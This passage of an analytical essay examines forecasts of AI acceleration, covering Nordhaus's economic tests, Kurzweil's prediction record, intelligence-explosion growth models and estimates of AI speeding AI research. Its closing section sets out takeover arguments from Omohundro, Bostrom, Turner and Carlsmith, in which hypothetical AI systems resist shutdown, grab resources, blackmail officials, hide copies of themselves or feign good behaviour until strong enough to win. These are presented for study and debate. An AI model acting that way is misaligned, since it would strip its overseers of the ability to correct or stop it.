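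Whether cheaper computing accelerates growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, a fall in the price of computing leads producers to use so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. Computing then comes to dominate production, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below one, the share falls, and the scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed supply of labour, machines that improve by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about seventy years.

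He first tested the demand side by asking whether American consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. They were shifting it slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. He then applied six tests to production, mostly with data up to 2014 or 2015.

| What the test measures | Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
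|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity above one | About one: ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s: negative |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly: positive |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly: negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly: positive |
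| Productivity gains outside computing that official figures for computing miss | Rapid growth | None across industry as a whole: negative |

The economy passed two of the six tests, both weakly. In the simulation, growth reaches 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in capital's share and found that it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, while the share of information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the Singularity "is not near".

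These dates deserve less confidence than the test results. Nordhaus extrapolated slow trends in straight lines, which he called a primitive exercise, and Kurzweil's main complaint about other forecasters is that they do this. The elasticity also describes past machines. A computer that could only do payroll accounts was a poor substitute for most workers, but we can infer little from this about one that can do research. If AI suddenly gained that ability, the national accounts might show nothing unusual until afterwards. The tests count most strongly against the idea that a gradual takeoff was already under way in 2014.

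Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, the data contradicted four of the paper's six predictions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned the indicators into a regular tracker, with fixed rules for judging how strongly each points to a takeoff. The lab warns that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

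The productivity test looks less negative on recent data. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He thinks the benefits of AI are starting to appear. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, is doubtful. Its *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, one year of 2.7 percent growth is much closer to the growth of the late 1990s than to 20 percent.

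### How accurate his dated predictions were

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has published many predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 percent. He judged only three simply wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, organized separately, rated 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

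Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors. The results, as reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, were considerably worse:

| Who judged the predictions | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% wrong (most of the rest "partially correct") |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
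| The second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from how people divide and interpret the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed forecast scored one out of two. Kurzweil also wrote loosely about what would be "common" or "typical", so a reader who checks only whether a device exists will often agree with him, but one who checks whether most people own it will not. He read his own predictions more generously than the volunteers did, and they may have overlooked some products that did exist.

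The percentage of correct predictions is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult they were. The assessors' favourite prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Many of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images, and one wrong idea could make several predictions false. Two predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of a pandemic. Armstrong thought even 30 percent accuracy was far better than chance for such specific claims. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

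Kurzweil set the 2045 date for the Singularity forty years ahead, so the fall from 42 to 24 percent matters more for that prediction than either figure. It suggests that he was considerably less accurate when he looked twenty years ahead instead of ten, although the comparison is rough because the groups of assessors were different.

### What a fitted curve can show about a risk

The price of computing has fallen for more than a century, through several changes of technology. Anyone who says that AI will stall because one kind of chip has reached its limits has to explain why this limit would stop progress when earlier ones did not. The long fall in price makes a Singularity somewhat more likely than it would be if computing had not improved since 1970.

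However, fitting a curve to past data does not show how probable the forecast is. A statistician can calculate a margin of error from the scatter of the points, but only by assuming that the formula is right. The data so far fit both an exponential and an S-curve, and the choice between them can move the predicted date of the Singularity by centuries or remove it altogether. By Bayes's rule, cheap computing should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds that AI will keep improving rather than level off.

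The curve is even less informative about a takeover. Kurzweil often appeared in debates with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's view of what was technically possible, because they expected much the same machines, but they disagreed about what people should do. In one essay, Kurzweil predicted both that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remained biological. His measurements of how much computing a dollar buys are not evidence that such minds would choose to serve.

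## Growth models of an intelligence explosion

Good assumed that each improvement to a machine makes the next one at least as easy, and we can't test that assumption with Kurzweil's charts of past prices. Economists and mathematicians study it with growth models, in which the speed of AI progress depends on how capable AI already is. The models turn a vague disagreement about feedback into one about a few numbers, and researchers have recently begun to measure some of those numbers inside AI companies.

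### The growth equation

The usual starting point is:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent r describes how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and A grows exponentially. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. When r is between 0 and 1, progress still speeds up as A rises, but A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

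Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Exponent r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 4 |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | infinite |

With r = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)^2. A reaches 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99 years, and the curve has a finite-time singularity at year 2. With r = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)^2, and A takes 18 years to reach 100. Yet after three months the two curves differ by only about 3 percent, so an observer with a slightly inaccurate measure of AI capability could not tell which curve the world was following.

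### Where the exponent comes from

Economists often begin with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is above 0, a team of fixed size improves technology by a smaller percentage each year. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers had grown too.

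AI changes this if it supplies the research labour. As Ord explains, recent models let A measure the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers add more than the harder problems take away. For example, r is 1.3 if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, but 0.7 if the two values are swapped.

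Other writers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, but their values generally differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

Ord points out that A measures only efficiency, so this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. A laboratory that once ran a thousand AI researchers might run a million, none of them more intelligent than before. He calls this a "labour explosion". He also considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than making them more efficient. But the model assumes that the AI researchers can already do everything human researchers do, and running more copies would not supply an essential skill that they all lack.

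### Growth faster than exponential without infinity

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Even with r = 1.01 in the example above, A becomes infinite after 100 years. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on the form of the equation. If progress follows dA/dt = A log A instead, growth is double-exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, and never reaches infinity. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three. Growth could take this form if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, by learning from the others' work. Even a little duplicated effort could cancel this effect.

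Ord's argument about generation time implies that growth of this kind is much more likely. AI improves in rounds. A laboratory trains a model, the model helps with research, and the laboratory uses the results to train a better one. Suppose that each round takes a year in the example with r = 1.5, and that progress during a round depends on the value of A at its start. A then grows from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15 and 76 over four years. After two years, when the continuous model reaches infinity, A is only 4.8. Growth is still faster than exponential, because A multiplies by a larger factor each year, but A can't reach infinity in a finite number of finite steps.

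A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. It is enough for each round to take half as long as the one before. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, only about 12,000 fit into the first ten years, and the number completed remains finite at every later date. Ord proves that when the rounds do shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity in finite time even if each round adds only a single unit to it.

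In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to keep doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. Each doubling makes the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, manufacturers would still need some minimum time to build the new chips, however fast the AI systems designed them.

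Training AI models also takes time. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the automation of AI research, considered in 2025 whether AI could keep shortening the training of its successors, but did not suggest it could do so indefinitely. Some self-improvement loops are already very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organizes its own work, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

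Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. That limit might lie well below the best possible intelligence, for example if AI exhausts what one type of chip or neural network can do.

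Rapid progress could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, society would face ten years of developments every year. Ord also shows that measurements can't establish in advance whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on how the generation time and the gains per round behave at levels nobody has reached. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

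The choice of measure can also create an apparent singularity. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Ord notes that this figure could become infinite if a system never failed at the type of computer work in the test. Such a system might still be bad at learning new skills.

### How strong the feedback is now

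*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the feedback into links that researchers can measure separately. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a whole loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link weakens the loop.

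Suppose that 1 percent more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.8 percent. Multiplying these effects gives the loop through AI a strength of 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how quickly researchers find new ones, even without AI's help, and the economists add this direct effect to the 0.4. If it is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If the total were above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computers.

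Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1. They chose their values as follows:

1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The response of AI capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.
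3. The response of research to AI capability is almost unknown, so they worked out what it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, progress would keep accelerating on its own if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

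To roughly estimate the real figure, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

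But 9 percent is an average, and they believe the figure has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four points would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. No company has published figures detailed enough to rule this out.

The threshold could also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they don't know how much money it represents. If research inputs are growing much faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent. In a note for METR, where they work, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

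### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

The feedback could weaken even after becoming strong enough. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. With ten times as many AI researchers on the same machines, many would have to wait for their results. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu studied how far extra labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

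A part of the work that AI cannot improve may also limit overall progress. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to produce "growth spurts" that end when the stage AI cannot improve accounts for nearly all the cost.

A further problem is that some algorithms work well only in very large models. The economists illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals the amount of training compute multiplied by either itself or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory has 100 units of compute, raising the quality of its algorithms from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten. Improving them beyond 100 adds nothing until the laboratory buys more computers.

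If better AI brings in more money, companies can buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in a larger model, where it can sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. They expect this feedback to work more slowly because it requires building chips, data centres and a power supply.

An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI companies can check automatically whether a program runs faster, but nobody can check a business strategy in minutes. AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at most other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some evidence of this. Progress has sped up on three of its four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. The trend has stayed the same on the fourth, which allows AI systems only five attempts and no outside tools, though Epoch has only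 about a year of data from before the change in training methods.

The best score on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index has accelerated too, rising about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But a high score doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two highest-scoring models on the index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

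Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still spread to other fields. A system built only to improve algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, which would help where data are scarce.

### If AI did all the research

The estimate of 9 percent comes from laboratories where people still do much of the work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen after AI took over all of it. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that present gains are below the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

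They first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that takes a person one working day. These figures imply a workforce of 20 million AI researchers. They put the number between 2 million and 200 million, provided that AI with expert ability costs no more to run than today's systems.

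Whether this workforce could keep accelerating progress depends on the ratio λ/β. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research labour with past progress in three areas of AI. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent ranges extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are also compatible with slowing progress.

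Eth and Davidson had reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that a growing AI workforce could outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that algorithmic progress would not sustain an acceleration without further feedback. These claims can both be true, because β slows progress when the human workforce is fixed, but with AI labour the gains also add researchers. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

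Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Jones's equation normally assumes a λ below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same ratio, the tenfold acceleration takes about two years. The result is therefore not very sensitive to λ, but it depends on the ratio staying above 1 and on no other bottleneck appearing.

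The ratio also affects the threshold in the economists' calibration, which used a return to research of 1. With a return of 1.4, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each point on the index would have to raise productivity by about 11 percent, not far above the estimated 9 percent. With a return of 0.73, the threshold would be about 21 percent.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the ratio. Computing power grew rapidly during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from better machines. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by the number of people publishing papers, which may miss work in neighbouring fields. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and these could raise the ratio.

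### Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

Most of the published figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares several measures over time:

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by its AI system Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
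| Code added per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times that level in spring 2026 |
| How much Claude speeds up a small training program | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April 2026 |
| How often Claude's choice of next research step beats a person's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

The first two results measure quantity, and the company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The third is more impressive, because a skilled person would need four to eight hours for even a fourfold speed-up, but people had set the goal and the test of success. For the fourth, Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged which choice was better. The rise from 51 to 64 percent shows that Claude improved, but not that it usually has better judgement than the staff.

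The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, who were asked how much more they produced with Claude than they would have without any AI. Such self-estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI but believed it had made them faster.

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude doesn't work entirely on its own in any of the areas the company measured. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, according to the Chinese technology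 site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how the staff did each task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both steps could share this error.

The share of tasks also doesn't measure the gain in speed. If the 26 percent of tasks took up 26 percent of everyone's time, and Claude reduced that time to zero, research would become about 35 percent faster. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks where Claude assists people without leading.

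METR has since studied Anthropic with access to its staff and to test scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training.

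Progress can only double even when staff feel four times as productive, since they may write code four times as fast but still wait just as long for their experiments to finish. METR's figure is the better guide to feedback, because the next generation of AI benefits only from research that improves it.

Researchers have also tested whether AI can carry out whole projects. In April 2026, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

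Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that produced research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops sometimes have lower standards than the main conference. In a trial by Chenglei Si and colleagues with more than 100 language researchers, AI-generated ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra made four attempts at fully autonomous research, they found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. The accepted paper shows that AI can sometimes complete the whole process, but to estimate the strength of feedback, we would also need to know how often it succeeds and whether the results help anyone build better AI.

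### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find is an argument that β is high. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that it took about 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the density of computer chips in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because chip density increased about three-million-fold over the same period. Comparing the two growth rates gives a ratio λ/β of about 5. If the chips had done the design work themselves, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the growing difficulty.

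Chips are an unusually favourable case. Drug research, which Thorstad also cites, has slowed badly. Bloom's measure of effort also includes spending on equipment, which an AI workforce would not automatically increase.

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. Ord replies that this contrast can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so programs whose ratings rise by the same amount each year are growing exponentially stronger. Similarly, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues build this relationship into their model, and acceleration is still possible if each point speeds up research enough. Thorstad's evidence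 therefore matters most if the benefit of each additional point shrinks, but the economists think it has been growing so far.

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that what people can achieve depends heavily on their surroundings, tools and culture, noting that most people with exceptionally high measured intelligence do not make exceptional discoveries. He also described science as a self-improving system, since scientists build better instruments and use them to do more science. Yet in his view science progresses at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

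This is a good objection to stories about a lone program that rewrites itself overnight, but a weaker one to the growth models, which describe an entire laboratory with its computers, software and millions of AI workers. Such a laboratory would have much of the division of labour and shared knowledge that Chollet considers essential. The comparison with science also overlooks that more efficient AI software immediately lets a company run more AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't produce proportionally more physicists. Chollet would be right if those AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments, and the existing data can't rule that out.

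Ord explains that Chollet later defined intelligence, in 2019, as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so a system that performs well only after enormous amounts of training may not be very intelligent. By that standard, a company could make its AI far cheaper to run and far better at programming without making it much more intelligent. But a system needs only the skills that AI research requires to speed up that research. AI research could therefore accelerate a great deal before AI became more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

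## The step-by-step argument that AI could take control

Growth models describe how fast AI could improve, but not what a very capable system would do with its abilities. People who fear a takeover usually argue in four steps:

1. Developers will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so these systems will have a reason to seek both.
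3. Some of the systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
4. Enough of these systems, or a single one that is capable enough, could overpower the people and institutions that try to stop them.

The argument doesn't require a machine that hates people or an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

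The second step goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power helps it win. Such aims are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money.

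Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so it would not give up a foolish goal just because it became more intelligent. For example, a program designed to lose at chess would get better at losing as its intelligence increased.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As it grows more capable, it finds that it could make more paperclips if it controlled more metal, energy and factories. People might switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Eventually it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Bostrom, who did not expect anyone to build this machine, used it to show that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous without malice. But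 the example depends on a goal that no number of paperclips would satisfy, and on a machine that takes every opportunity to pursue it.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. A small example illustrates the idea behind a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to three. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it wants, so the second door is the right choice for three of the four possible goals. Being shut down is like taking the first door, because it leaves the agent only one outcome.

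However, the figure of three in four comes from treating all goals as equally likely. Developers don't pick a system's goals at random, so the example can't be used to estimate how often a trained system would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems such as Turner's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the argument to estimate the probability that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, 2021). He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith made the estimate while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

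He considered only systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

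| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
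| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had doubts about the second premise mainly because collections of specialized programs might do the work instead. He found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and its owners can monitor it and limit its abilities. He thought that just training systems strongly against any power-seeking people can observe might help a lot.

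The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, a disaster that people could survive. The fifth premise requires AI systems to keep gaining power while people fight back. They might pay people to work for them, blackmail officials or hide copies of themselves. But each serious failure would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. Carlsmith pointed out that many countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and that scientists have refrained from cloning people. He thought such corrections could fail if AI improved very quickly, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they were strong enough to win.

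In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, but he left the six figures in the report unchanged. When he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate has no end date, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

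The result depends heavily on the third and fifth premises, and nobody has measured either probability. If we keep the other four premises unchanged, lowering both from 40 to 10 percent reduces the total to 0.3 percent, while raising both to 80 percent increases it to 21 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. He wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly" and admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

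Someone who now considers the first two premises settled, but keeps Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for the other four, would get a total of about 10 percent.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Some critics think Carlsmith's individual probabilities are too high. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, how likely his premises were. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that they gave the fourth premise a probability of 25 percent and the fifth only 5 percent.

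Others think the method itself makes the total too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people who want to appear reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so almost any claim will look unlikely if they divide it into enough parts. Six premises at 50 percent each give a total of 1.6 percent, while three give 12.5 percent.

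Soares showed that multiplying probabilities in the same way can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, its chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if one of these conditions failed. He also argued that some claims do require many things to be true, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

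Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose you think AI systems are equally likely to turn out good or bad at hiding their goals. If they are good at it, you give the third and fifth premises 70 percent each, and if they are bad, 10 percent each. Each premise then has an overall probability of 40 percent, and multiplying the two gives 16 percent. But the probability that both are true is 49 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, which averages to 25 percent. The 16 percent figure is too low because, if the third premise is true, AI systems are probably good at hiding their goals, which makes the fifth more likely too. The same correction would raise Carlsmith's total from 5 to about 8 percent.

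The superforecasters' answers show a similar gap. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1 percent. Part of the gap could arise because the product of several medians need not match any one person's view.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which people can overestimate the probability of an outcome by adding up many routes to it. If there are twenty separate routes to a takeover, each with a true probability of 0.5 percent, the total is about 10 percent. Someone who guesses 2 percent for each would get about 40 percent, although no single guess looks unreasonable.

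Carlsmith and Soares still disagree when the argument is shortened to three premises. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Their results differ by a factor of about fifteen, mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from failure.

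### Grace's list of gaps

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is one of the most thorough lists of objections. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and she takes the risk seriously herself.

Grace first questioned what it means to pursue a goal. The paperclip machine always does whatever produces the most paperclips, but a system could behave like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable without using every possible means. Customers may even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to those who help the company in unforeseen ways. She also suggested that demand might stay mostly with systems that transform text or images without pursuing a goal. This has become less likely because AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act for hours, though such agents still don't have to be maximizers.

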